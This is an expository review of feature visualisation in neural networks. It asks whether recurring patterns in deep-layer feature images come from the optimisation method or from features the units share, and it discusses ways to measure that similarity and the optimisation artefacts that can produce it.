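# Recurring patterns in deep-layer feature visualisations: artefacts of the method or features the network shares

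## What is a feature visualisation, and what is the observation about deep layers?

A feature visualisation is an image optimised to activate one chosen part of an artificial neural network. Researchers make these images to find out what kind of input that part responds to. The optimisation usually starts from random noise and changes the image gradually until the part responds strongly. The result may look like woven rope or a dog's snout. In the deep layers of some image classifiers, the images for many different parts of the network look alike, and a few patterns seem to recur in most of them. This likeness could come from the network itself or from the way researchers make the images.

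### Layers, channels and receptive fields

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. It computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which calculates new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Most work on feature visualisation concerns convolutional networks, in which a layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. Each filter produces one number at every position, and these numbers form a two-dimensional map. In an example from *Feature Visualization I*, a tutorial on a personal website, 16 filters pass over an image of 256 by 256 pixels and produce 16 maps of 256 by 256 numbers each.

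Each map is a channel, and each number in it is the activation of one neuron. All the neurons in a channel have the same weights, so they compute the same function on different patches of the picture. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports hundreds of these evaluations for one image. The word "unit" covers neurons, channels and any chosen direction in a layer's activation space, which has one axis for each channel. Directions are included because the same method works on a weighted mixture of channels.

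The pixels that can affect a neuron make up its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a simple chain of layers, where k is the width of each layer's filter and s its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at a time:

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

Two layers with filters three wide, the first with stride 2, give a receptive field 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pixels wide. Because the strides multiply, the field widens quickly with depth. By the end of the network it is 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 699 in Inception v2, and in the newest networks of their survey it usually covers the whole image. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that the influence of pixels within the field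 follows a bell curve, greatest at the centre, and that the effective field, where pixels have a noticeable influence, is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A deep neuron can depend on almost any pixel, but in practice depends mostly on those near the middle of its field.

### From noise to a feature image

The standard method is activation maximisation, a name that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace to Erhan, Bengio and others. Write x for the image, a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit, and R(x) for a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural-looking. The method looks for the x that makes

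a(x) − λR(x)

as large as possible, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. It does so by gradient ascent:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂(a(xₜ) − λR(xₜ)) / ∂xₜ

For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the total would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and ε sets the step size. The calculation is nearly the same as in training a network, except that the weights stay frozen and the image changes. The function a(x) is non-convex and can have many separate peaks, so the climb may stop at one that is not the highest.

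The first example in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) is unit 11 of layer 4a in the classifier GoogLeNet. The run starts from random noise. At each step, the program pads the picture, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. The network computes the unit's activation on this altered picture, and the program computes the gradient with respect to the original. Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, then makes a small change to the original, with a learning rate of 0.05. The picture after 2,560 steps is the unit's feature image. Throughout the run, the program represents the picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies, scaled so that coarse shapes are as easy to change as fine detail.

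Without shifting and rotating the image, the optimisation produces fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but looks like nothing a person would recognise. Random shifts suppress patterns that activate the unit only at one exact alignment of pixels. They are one form of image prior, which is any constraint that keeps the picture natural-looking, from a smoothness penalty to a generative model.

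Researchers still use activation maximisation, with varying settings. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise and penalises both large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activation of a group of neurons. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare activation maximisation with searching a dataset for strongly activating photographs and with several ways of steering an image generator. They argue that activation maximisation can produce images that strongly activate a unit but lie outside the range of natural images. The units they study come from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learnt dictionary.

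What a feature image shows also depends on the quantity that stands in for a(x). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert distinguish five objectives. With h(i, j, c) for the activation at row i and column j of channel c, they are:

| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | h(i, j, c) at one position |
| Channel | the sum of h(i, j, c) over every position in channel c |
| Layer | the sum of h(i, j, c)² over every position and channel |
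| Class logit | the network's raw score for one class |
| Class probability | the same score after the softmax, which turns all the raw scores into probabilities |

A class probability can rise just because the scores of the other classes fall, and Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures by optimising the logits instead. The layer objective, which is used to make DeepDream pictures, does not target individual units, so it cannot show whether two units have similar images. Most of the published images of GoogLeNet's inner layers come from the channel objective.

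### The usual account: from edges to objects

Much of the standard account is based on GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet image recognition competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It is 22 layers deep and consists mostly of modules that run filters of several sizes in parallel and stack the resulting maps into one layer (*A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, 2018). It has nine of these modules, labelled 3a to 5b, and the appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows a picture for every channel in all nine.

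The pictures from layers before 3a show edges, plain colours and simple patterns, and those from 3a and 3b show textures. Parts of objects, such as dogs' eyes, appear in 4a. Layer 4b has billiard balls, as well as trees in front of sky and ground, and 4c has wheels, houses and dogs on leashes. The pictures in 4d show particular kinds of animal snout, though some units in that layer respond to several unrelated things. One unit in 4e responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros. The pictures in 5a are harder to read but often still quite specific, showing candles, brass instruments or traffic lights.

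*Zoom In* describes a mechanism for this progression. It traces the connections between units and finds that the network assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car from wheels and windows. If each layer combines features from the previous layer into more specific ones, the images should become more distinct from one another with depth, because there are far more kinds of object than edge orientations. Similar-looking images in deep layers are therefore unexpected.

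Other convolutional networks show much the same progression. In VGG-M, according to *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), the patterns grow substantially more complex with depth, while in the deeper VGG-VD the complexity builds up more gradually. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) report edge-like stripes in the first blocks of MobileNet, a small network, then honeycombs and spirals in the middle, and fur, eyes and flower-like shapes towards the end. All of these are descriptions by eye, often of only the first few channels in a layer. They show that the pictures get more elaborate, but none of these studies set out to measure whether the pictures also get more different from each other.

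The account also holds up less well in the deepest layers. The appendix describes the images in 5b, the last module, as "mostly nonsensical collages". *Feature Visualization I* found similarly jumbled images in the final modules of GoogLeNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50. Something related may happen outside convolutional networks. For UNI, a 24-layer transformer for pathology slides, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) mostly uses layer 14, on the grounds that deeper layers gave "increasingly specialized and fragmented representations". However, the images in a layer could all be hard to interpret and still differ from one another.

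### The observation, stated precisely

The claim about likeness is that in some networks, past some layer, the feature images of many different units in the same layer resemble one another. A recurring pattern is a visual motif that appears in many of those images. Comparing the images is fair only if they were made with the same objective, image prior and other settings, and it requires a standard for "alike". Repeated runs on a single unit provide a natural one. When *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* started the search for the same unit from four different random images, the results differed by a mixture of geometric and stylistic changes. If the images of two different units differ no more than that, it seems reasonable to call them alike.

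The clearest report is He and Pugeault's *Deep saliency* (2018). They took VGG-19, a classifier already trained on the ImageNet classes, and trained it further to predict which parts of a picture attract a viewer's gaze. Then they compared the patterns for individual neurons before and after. The patterns had changed little in the first three pooling layers, where the network shrinks its maps. In deeper layers, all the neurons now appeared to respond most strongly to variations on a central spot against a contrasting surround. He and Pugeault also fed the pattern for the first neuron of the fifth pooling layer back into the network. It excited that neuron, but some of the other 511 even more, which they interpreted as redundancy in the network's code.

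He and Pugeault set a single value in an otherwise empty map and projected it backwards through the filters to the pixels, rather than using activation maximisation. A point that spreads outwards in this way might well produce a round pattern. The procedure can't be the whole explanation, because the same steps gave very different patterns on VGG-19 before the extra training. But the result still calls for caution, because they judged the likeness by eye and, for the deepest layer, printed patterns for 64 of the 512 channels.

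Activation maximisation provides a smaller piece of evidence. *Feature Visualization I* tracked the average activation of every channel in GoogLeNet's layer 5a while maximising channel 5. Another channel, near number 350, ended up only slightly less active than the target. This result covers one pair of channels and shows that a single image can excite both, which is weaker than showing that the images optimised for each channel match. Scattered reports like these do not establish a general rule about deep layers.

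### Repetition within one image

This is different from the more familiar kind of repetition, where one motif fills a single feature image. The channel objective directly encourages that kind because it adds up the activations at every position, and all positions share the same weights. A pattern that excites the channel in one place therefore increases the objective by the same amount wherever else it fits.

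The tutorial shows how this happens in a layer of InceptionV3 where each channel is a grid of 17 by 17 neurons. For one channel, maximising a single neuron changed only the part of the image at that neuron's position, where rope-like strands appeared. As more neurons were maximised, row by row, the ropes spread until they covered the image. Each added neuron also changed distant parts of the image, and the tutorial leaves the reason open. In another channel of the same layer, a single neuron affected a much wider area. The tiling is clearest in the early layers of GoogLeNet because their receptive fields are small. According to the appendix, the patterns in layer 4c are complex enough that looking at images from the neuron objective instead can often help.

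Repetition within an image doesn't imply repetition between units, or vice versa. One unit's image might be full of ropes and another's full of wheels, though the two units have nothing in common. Sixty channels might also each give a single dog's eye in an otherwise plain image, so that the repetition is only between units. The neuron objective helps to distinguish these cases because it rewards the pattern at only one position. Tiling should therefore mostly disappear, while a likeness between units should remain.

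Tiling may not disappear completely. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for the "bell pepper" output with several pieces of pepper scattered about, and they point out that adding more local pieces is an easy way to raise an activation. Zhu and Cangelosi likewise found clusters of ladybirds and butterflies in MobileNet's class images. Tiling can also make two pictures look more alike than their motifs are, because the pictures share a regular layout.

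### Candidate explanations

If the images of different units still look alike once tiling is out of the way, several causes could be responsible, alone or together:

- The search may end in the same place for different units even though better and more distinct images exist, which is optimisation collapse.
- The objective and the image prior may favour the same picture for many units, since the usual objective rewards the target's activation without penalising anyone else's: an image for the "hartebeest" output, Nguyen and colleagues note, is likely to excite "impala" strongly as well.
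- The training photographs may contain so much of one kind of thing, such as dogs, that many units come to respond to it.
- A deep layer may have fewer distinct features than it has channels, with most of its activity varying along a few common directions in activation space.
- Many units may respond to the same property of ordinary photographs, a shared feature, in which case their images look alike because the units really do overlap.

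## How widespread is the repetition, and how can it be measured?

The evidence for recurring patterns comes from a handful of networks, and in most cases researchers compared the feature images by eye. No published study seems to be designed to measure how similar a layer's feature images are and how that similarity changes with depth. A few studies of network compression come close, because researchers grouped similar feature images to delete duplicate filters.

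### The reported cases

He and Pugeault printed all 64 patterns for the first pooling layer of their saliency network. For the other four pooling layers, which have 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels, they printed the first 64. These are a fair sample because the order of channels in a trained network is arbitrary. If all 64 patterns in a layer show one motif, that motif very probably covers at least 95 per cent of the layer. It is less certain that they do all show one motif, because "variations on a central spot" is a loose description that could fit many pictures, and He and Pugeault did not compute how similar the patterns are.

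Their procedure also leaves some doubt about the pattern's shape. A pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small block and discards its position, so reversing it requires positions recorded from a real input picture. He and Pugeault had no input picture, so they enlarged the map by repeating its values. When they raised the starting value from 0.5 to 3, the pattern spread outwards like ripples, which they took as a sign of its energy. But the output of every step they describe is proportional to its input, so a larger starting value should only make the same picture brighter. The spread probably comes from faint outer rings becoming visible.

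The test in which one neuron's pattern excited other neurons more strongly is also narrow. It used a single pattern, and He and Pugeault measured each neuron's response by summing its map. They attributed the stronger responses to the general similarity of the patterns, but the same pattern also suppressed some neurons. They give no corresponding result for VGG-19 before the extra training, so the test doesn't show whether that training increased the overlap.

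GoogLeNet is the natural comparison because the appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every channel from 3a to 5b rather than a selection. Its comments describe only textures in 3a and 3b, but a wide range of subjects in each layer from 4a to 5a. They mention "many wheel detectors" in 4c, so some motifs recur there, but the appendix gives no count. Even for 5b, where one might expect a dominant pattern, they describe collages rather than one repeated motif. The evidence in *Feature Visualization I* for InceptionV3 and ResNet-50 comes from a much smaller sample, mostly eight channels per layer.

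*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested whether people could use GoogLeNet's feature images to predict which photographs would excite a unit. They did reasonably well across most layers, although example photographs usually helped them more. If all the images in a deep layer were nearly identical, they would not show how the units differ, and people could do well only if the units also responded alike. The result therefore also counts against widespread optimisation collapse in this network, but it does not rule out shared features.

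### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers, which a series of blocks updates. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between patches, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each patch separately. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied activation maximisation to both layers. Their main model, ViT-B16, has 12 blocks and uses 768 numbers per patch, which the feed-forward layer expands to 3,072 and then compresses again. They maximised the sum of one of these numbers over all patches, the counterpart of the channel objective. Starting from random noise, they ran 400 steps with random shifts, colour changes and added noise, and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels.

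The images differed between the attention and feed-forward parts of the network. Attention uses three lists of numbers for each patch, called the query, the key and the value. Images optimised for entries in these lists were mostly fine-grained noise, with no visible difference between early and deep layers. Images optimised for the 3,072 numbers inside the feed-forward layer ranged from textures through parts to whole objects, much as in convolutional networks. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the 768 numbers in each list are too few for the concepts the network has to represent, so that each number mixes several concepts, and that this mixing gets worse with depth.

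*Transformer and Mixer Features*, an informal survey on a personal website, however, shows recognisable patterns for single neurons in the block outputs of ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16, after the feed-forward layer has compressed its activations back to fewer dimensions. The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't seem to determine whether an image is usable. But the two sets of images come from different models and settings, so the disagreement may be smaller than it appears.

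Neither study reports a dominant motif. The noisy images from the attention layers look alike, though noise images that look alike can have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel. Ghiasi and colleagues also report that images for the same feature number resemble each other in successive layers. They attribute this to skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so carry an activation forward. This repetition is between layers, and it could occur even if all the images within each layer were different.

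### Counts from network compression

Pruning deletes some of a network's filters to reduce the computation needed to run it. In *Functionality-Oriented Convolutional Filter Pruning*, Qin, Yu and Liu (2018) looked for filters that could be deleted because others did the same job. They made a feature image for every filter in the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and grouped the images in each layer by k-means, a procedure that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters, K, so that each item is close to the centre of its cluster. They measured the distance between two images as the squared difference between them, pixel by pixel. They set aside filters that resembled no others and clustered about 93 per cent of the total. The last column below gives the number of clustered filters divided by the number of clusters.

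| Layer | Clustered filters | Clusters | Filters per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1_1 | 62 | 15 | 4.1 |
| Conv1_2 | 64 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Conv2_1 | 128 | 20 | 6.4 |
| Conv2_2 | 121 | 31 | 3.9 |
| Conv3_1 | 251 | 26 | 9.7 |
| Conv3_2 | 251 | 24 | 10.5 |
| Conv3_3 | 239 | 14 | 17.1 |
| Conv4_1 | 447 | 27 | 16.6 |
| Conv4_2 | 437 | 28 | 15.6 |
| Conv4_3 | 439 | 38 | 11.6 |
| Conv5_1 | 500 | 46 | 10.9 |
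| Conv5_2 | 503 | 61 | 8.2 |
| Conv5_3 | 506 | 40 | 12.7 |

Qin and colleagues find that the number of clusters tends to grow with depth, and they attribute this to the greater variety of complex patterns. But deeper layers also have more filters. The clusters are larger in the deep layers than in the first four, which suggests more repetition, but they are largest in the middle of the network. The average cluster shrinks by half from Conv4_1 to Conv5_2 and grows again only in the final layer. The number of filters cannot explain these changes, because the last six layers all have 512. If anything, these figures suggest that repetition peaks around Conv3_3 and Conv4_1.

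I would not put much weight on the peak, because the averages depend on K.

Qin and colleagues describe trying every value up to half the number of filters and keeping the largest, but the values in the table are well below half, perhaps because they removed the clusters with a single filter. K-means will also divide any collection into clusters, even an evenly spread one. An average doesn't show whether one cluster dominates, because one cluster of 300 filters and many tiny ones could give the same figure as a set of equal clusters.

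Their pruning results show how far the clusters correspond to real duplicates. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of tiny pictures, deleting 45 per cent of the filters cluster by cluster lowered accuracy only from 93.25 to 91.13 per cent before any retraining. A standard method that ignores the images lowered it to 73.24 per cent. With ten classes of full-sized ImageNet photographs, however, filters with similar pictures were far from interchangeable. Deleting 40 per cent of them lowered accuracy from 93.76 to 25.13 per cent, hardly better than the 21.22 and 24.37 per cent from two standard methods.

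Similar images also appear well before the deep layers. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Neural Network Filter Pruning*, found "many similar patterns inside each layer" of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Hubens, Mancas and colleagues (2022), in *Improve Convolutional Neural Network Pruning by Maximizing Filter Variety*, highlight three large clusters in the first layer of AlexNet. Some repetition is therefore normal at any depth, and anyone making a claim about deep layers has to show that repetition is greater there.

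The most direct measurement of similarity by depth uses guided back-propagation patterns, which show the pixels in a photograph that would raise a channel's activation. In *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) computed these patterns for each channel of ResNet34 on ImageNet photographs, then correlated the patterns of every pair of channels in a layer. As the layers widened from 128 to 512 channels, the correlations rose and their spread narrowed. The wider layers are also deeper, so either width or depth could be responsible. Many of the patterns for one photograph may also share the outlines of its scene, whereas feature images start from noise and have no scene in common.

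Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the network with a penalty that makes its filters less similar. The correlations in layer 27 fell, and the error rate on ImageNet fell from 26.70 to 25.87 per cent, so at least some of the similarity in the ordinary network is unnecessary for the task.

When researchers group channels by their responses to photographs, the groups in published examples are small. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a cluster of channels for water and another of four channels for dogs' legs in a deep layer of VGG-16. The layer has 512 channels, so these groups are much smaller than they would be if most channels shared a few patterns.

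### The effective number of patterns

A count of clusters gives equal weight to a motif found in 300 images and one found in three. A measure of dominance should give the common motif more weight. One suitable measure is often called the participation ratio.

First, convert each of the n feature images into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. This conversion is the embedding. Scale every list, treated as a vector, to length 1, and take the dot product of each pair. The result is 1 for images with the same description and 0 for unrelated ones. Arrange these values in an n by n similarity matrix S and compute its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which give the amount of the collection that lies along each of n perpendicular directions. The effective number of patterns is

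N = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If every pair among four images has a similarity of 0.9, one eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, for the direction the images share, and the other three are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The eigenvalues sum to 4 and their squares sum to 13.69 + 0.03 = 13.72, so N = 4² / 13.72, or about 1.17. N would be 1 if the four images were identical and 4 if they were unrelated, so these images are little more varied than a single pattern.

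N can also be computed without eigenvalues. Every image has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the eigenvalues add up to n, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries of S. N is therefore 1 divided by the average of the squared similarities, including each image's similarity to itself.

Suppose a layer has 64 images, of which 48 are identical and the other 16 are each unrelated to any other image. N is 64² / (48² + 16), or about 1.8. If the 64 images instead form eight equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, N is 8. Counting distinct patterns would give 17 for the first layer and 8 for the second, which would make the layer with a dominant motif look more varied.

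N depends on the number of images as well as how similar they are. If every pair has a similarity of 0.1, a layer with 64 channels has about 39 effective patterns and a layer with 512 has about 84. A fair comparison between layers uses the same number of randomly chosen units from each and repeats the sampling several times.

### How the measurement can mislead

The choice of embedding can change how much repetition is found. Pixel distance, which Qin and colleagues used, treats a dog's eye on the left and the same eye on the right as very different images, so it can hide a recurring motif. It can also suggest repetition where there is none, because two images with the same grey background match in most of their pixels whatever they show in the middle. Hubens and colleagues instead passed their feature images through the convolutional part of AlexNet, which is less sensitive to position.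 But they chose the number of clusters according to how many filters they wanted to delete, so that number doesn't measure how many patterns there are either.

A trained embedding can make all feature images seem alike. AlexNet learned from photographs, which differ from feature images in colour and texture, and its embedding may mostly register that difference. Even a modest similarity shared by every pair greatly reduces the number of effective patterns. At a similarity of 0.3, a layer of 512 images gives about 11, and adding more images could never raise the number above 1 / 0.3² (about 11.1).

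Subtracting the average embedding from every image would remove this common background, but it could also remove the finding. In the example of four images with similarity 0.9, subtracting the average and rescaling raises N from 1.17 to 3, the highest value four images can reach after this step. Leaving the average in and comparing N with reference values is safer. One reference value comes from repeated runs on a single unit, which often converge to similar images from different random starts, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Another comes from an equal number of varied photographs, subject to the caveat about colour and texture.

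If the network under study is also used to embed the images, activations in the layer being visualised may separate images that look the same to a person, because each image was optimised to activate a different unit. These activations are more useful for the cross-activation matrix, which measures how strongly each unit responds to the other units' images.

The choice of where "deep" begins matters just as much. In the figures for VGG-16, average cluster size quadruples from Conv1_1 to Conv4_1, then halves from Conv4_1 to Conv5_2, so a paper that compared only two layers could show either trend. Plotting cluster size for every layer would show both changes and remove the need to choose a starting layer.

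Selective display can make repetition look rarer or more common than it is. Authors who want to show what a network has learned tend to choose clear, varied pictures, which hides repetition. Ghiasi and colleagues tested their method on 38 models, but their printed examples for the base-sized models all come from the first 60 of a layer's 3,072 features, and they skip many of those 60. An author who wants to delete duplicates will instead draw attention to the images that match.

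Small samples can mislead even when the images are chosen at random. If a quarter of a layer's units had the same motif, a random sample of eight images would miss it about one time in ten, and would often include it only once or twice, too few times for a reader to notice. Hand-picked figures cannot show whether any motif dominates a layer. To establish that, researchers would need to publish all the images from the layer, or a random sample large enough to estimate how common each motif is.

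## Can the optimisation give different units the same image?

Activation maximisation can give two units similar images even when the units respond to different things. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that gradient ascent seeks only a local maximum, and most runs stop after a fixed number of steps whether or not they have reached one. The similarity counts as optimisation collapse only if each unit also has another image that activates it more strongly and looks less like the other units' images. No published experiment seems to have shown this for the hidden units of a deep layer. But pooling layers, silent units, a shared starting image and a few dominant input patterns could each lead different runs to similar images, and there is at least some evidence on each.

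### Fine patterns from pooling and strides

The program computes a unit's gradient by working backwards through the network from the unit to the pixels. At a max-pooling layer, the whole gradient for a block goes to the position of its largest value, so in a two-by-two block the other three positions receive nothing. Strided filters have a milder effect. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between only once. The gradient therefore tends to alternate between strong and weak from one pixel to the next, in a checkerboard. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues say these operations are an important part of why unconstrained runs fill up with fine noise, though they add that they do not fully understand why this happens.

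In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by splitting the gradients of image classifiers into coarse and fine components with a Fourier transform. They then fitted a straight line to strength against frequency. The steeper the downward slope, the less fine detail the gradient contains. In ResNet50 the slope jumped at each max-pooling layer between the network's blocks, and an untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over each pooling window, the gradients had clearly less fine detail. VGG16 behaved in much the same way.

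The comparison with the untrained network shows that the fine detail comes largely from the architecture, not from what the network has learned. The gradients of all the units in a layer pass back through the same pooling layers. On a given image, the largest value in each block is in the same position whichever unit the program started from, so the gaps fall in the same places for every unit. Deeper units have more pooling layers between them and the pixels, so the effect should grow with depth, as the claim about deep layers requires.

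However, this mechanism produces speckle. It could make a set of noisy images look alike, but it does not explain why a dog's eye or a central spot would recur. Muzellec and colleagues also filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and found that the filtered gradient predicted the network's output after a small change to the image almost as well as the original did. Most of what distinguishes one unit from another may therefore lie in the coarser part of the gradient, which pooling affects less.

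The usual remedies also work fairly well. After a one-pixel shift, the checkerboard falls on different pixels, so it largely averages out over many random shifts. In *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi explain the benefit of shifting in this way, as counteracting the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers, and show that it produces larger and crisper shapes for AlexNet's "tree frog" output. Without this step, the artefacts still appear. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes them in images optimised to match a concept's direction in activation space, and uses the random transformations from *Feature Visualization* to suppress them.

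### Silent units and blocked gradients

Most of the convolutional networks in this literature pass each activation through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and so has zero slope for them. If a run maximises a unit's activation after the ReLU, and the unit's value before the ReLU is negative everywhere on the starting noise, the gradient of the activation is zero. Only the penalty R(x) can then change the image, and it does so in the same way for every such unit. A smoothness penalty, for example, would fade the noise into an even grey. A layer with 200 such units would yield 200 identical images from the same starting noise, and the images would show nothing about what the units respond to.

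This extreme case is easy to spot because the unit's activation is still zero at the end of the run. Maximising the unit's value before its ReLU avoids this case. But the ReLUs in earlier layers still block part of the gradient, and the run may increase the unit's value through whichever earlier units are active on the starting image.

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, argue that this partial blockage is serious. They built small functions whose best image is pure white, with pixel values running from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and tested whether gradient ascent finds it. It fails when the function is the sum of the ReLUs of all the pixels, because pixels that start below zero never move. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of by zero, lets them move, but slowly.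 In a deep network this slowdown multiplies across layers. With a slope of 0.1, a path through three units with negative inputs carries a thousandth of the gradient, so patterns that are already active at the start strengthen much faster.

Some functions also have false peaks. One of their examples, for a single pixel x, is

f(x) = LReLU(x) + LReLU(−px)

where LReLU is the leaky ReLU. With p = 0.2 and s = 0.1, f rises with slope 0.98 for positive x, but falls with slope −0.1 for negative x. A pixel that starts slightly below zero therefore moves away from white and ends up black, where f is 0.1, although white would give 0.98. Over a whole picture, the result has the same arrangement of light and dark pixels as the starting noise.

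Linse and colleagues then tried a remedy on the class outputs of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They left the network unchanged when computing its activations, but gave its ReLUs a positive slope for negative values when computing the gradient. All the steps had the same length, so only their direction differed. The mean activations, which they give approximately, were:

| Steps | Blur and small rotations | Ordinary gradient | Modified gradient |
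|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | Yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | No | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | Yes | 100 | 130 |

Ordinary gradient ascent clearly stops short of images that excite the same output more. Optimisation collapse also requires those images to differ more from one another than the ones gradient ascent finds. Linse and colleagues did not measure this, although they describe shapes that are more distinct and more typical of each class.

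A further result comes closer to showing that the optimisation can give different units the same image. When they raised the slope to 0.3, far beyond its best range, animal faces appeared in the image for "poncho". They report that this happens even for classes unrelated to animals or faces, and they speculate that a dominant part of the network deals with facial features. Activations also fall at very high slopes, so images that activate these classes more strongly certainly exist. Changing only the search, with the network and the objective fixed, seems to have put one motif into the images for unrelated classes. But this took a deliberately distorted gradient, and the paper shows only one such class.

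A gentler change can have the opposite effect. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) also altered only the backward calculation. They replaced the ReLU's abrupt cutoff with a gradual one and softened max-pooling's selection of a single value. They then changed photographs in ten steps towards a chosen class, using ResNet50, VGG and PVT, a vision transformer. The ordinary gradient added mostly noise, while the altered one added recognisable parts of the target, such as an ostrich's neck and beak, to photographs that contained no ostrich.

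The network evidently has class-specific directions that the plain gradient obscures. However, Satkiewicz and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and used no random shifts or other image prior in either version. Their comparison therefore shows a weakness of gradient ascent without priors, and it may have little bearing on images made with the usual ones.

### The starting image

If a program uses the same random seed for every unit, all the runs begin from the same noise. Whatever noise remains at the end is common to all the images. Treat each image as a list of pixel values, measured from mid-grey, and let the starting noise have length 1. If each run adds a change of length r, and these changes are unrelated to each other and to the noise, the cosine between two finished images is

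1 / (1 + r²)

For r = 1 the similarity is 0.5, which is considerable given that the images' added content has nothing in common. For r = 3 it is only 0.1. So leftover noise can inflate a pixel-based measure when runs are short, but a viewer would be unlikely to mistake it for a recurring motif.

The starting image could have a larger influence by determining which maximum the optimisation reaches. Linse and colleagues found that different starts produced very different patterns in one of their toy problems. In early work on activation maximisation, Erhan and others had reliably reached the same maximum from different random images. Linse and colleagues suspect that the search has become much less reliable because modern networks have more layers and use ReLUs instead of smoother functions.

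However, starting from the same noise does not guarantee the same image. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports six runs for each class with the same starting noise, settings and fixed seed, which gave similar but not identical images. The differences probably come from rounding, because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run. If differences that small can change the image for a single class, a shared start alone seems unlikely to give hundreds of different units the same image.

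Mahendran and Vedaldi tested several random starts more systematically, though mostly on a different task, inversion, in which the program adjusts an image until its activations in some layer match those of a given photograph. They inverted 24 photographs from 24 random starts each, in the layers of AlexNet, to check that differences between the results were not simply failures to escape bad optima. The standard deviation of the relative error was about 0.02 or less, except with their strongest image prior. With enough weight on the match, the errors themselves were between 0.1 and 0.2, so almost all the runs did about equally well.

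This is reassuring about gradient ascent in general, but it does not carry over directly to activation maximisation. Inversion has to match every activation in the layer, whereas activation maximisation raises only one number, which leaves the rest of the image much freer. For activation maximisation, Mahendran and Vedaldi also used the prior setting that gave less consistent errors in inversion, showed only four starts per unit, and reported no final activations. One unit gave four variants of a vehicle's wheel, which suggests that the wheel reflects the unit and not the starting noise.

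In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for seven regions of the visual cortex, using a model that predicts brain activity from the activations of a video network. For each region they made five images with identical settings but different random seeds, running 3,000 steps for each image. They describe the kind of pattern as stable across seeds, with only its geometry changing. For example, the images showed streaks for a region that responds to motion, facial features for one that responds to faces, and parallel lines for one that responds to places. They could not always tell apart the images for the two earliest regions, V1 and V2.

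Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images in the grid with the clearest face their method had produced, so the grid is slightly less representative than it looks. Still, the streaks and lines are hard to explain if the optimisation always produces the same image. Even the similarity between the V1 and V2 images can be explained by the two regions responding to similar things in the brain.

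Bladon and Bent's search may have been incomplete, because their image for V2 gave V1 a predicted activation of 0.158, slightly more than the 0.155 from their image for V1. A perfect search for V1's strongest stimulus would have found an image at least as good as V2's. But the difference is tiny, and Bladon and Bent maximised V1's activity minus the average activity in the rest of the cortex, so the image for V1 may have scored higher on that measure.

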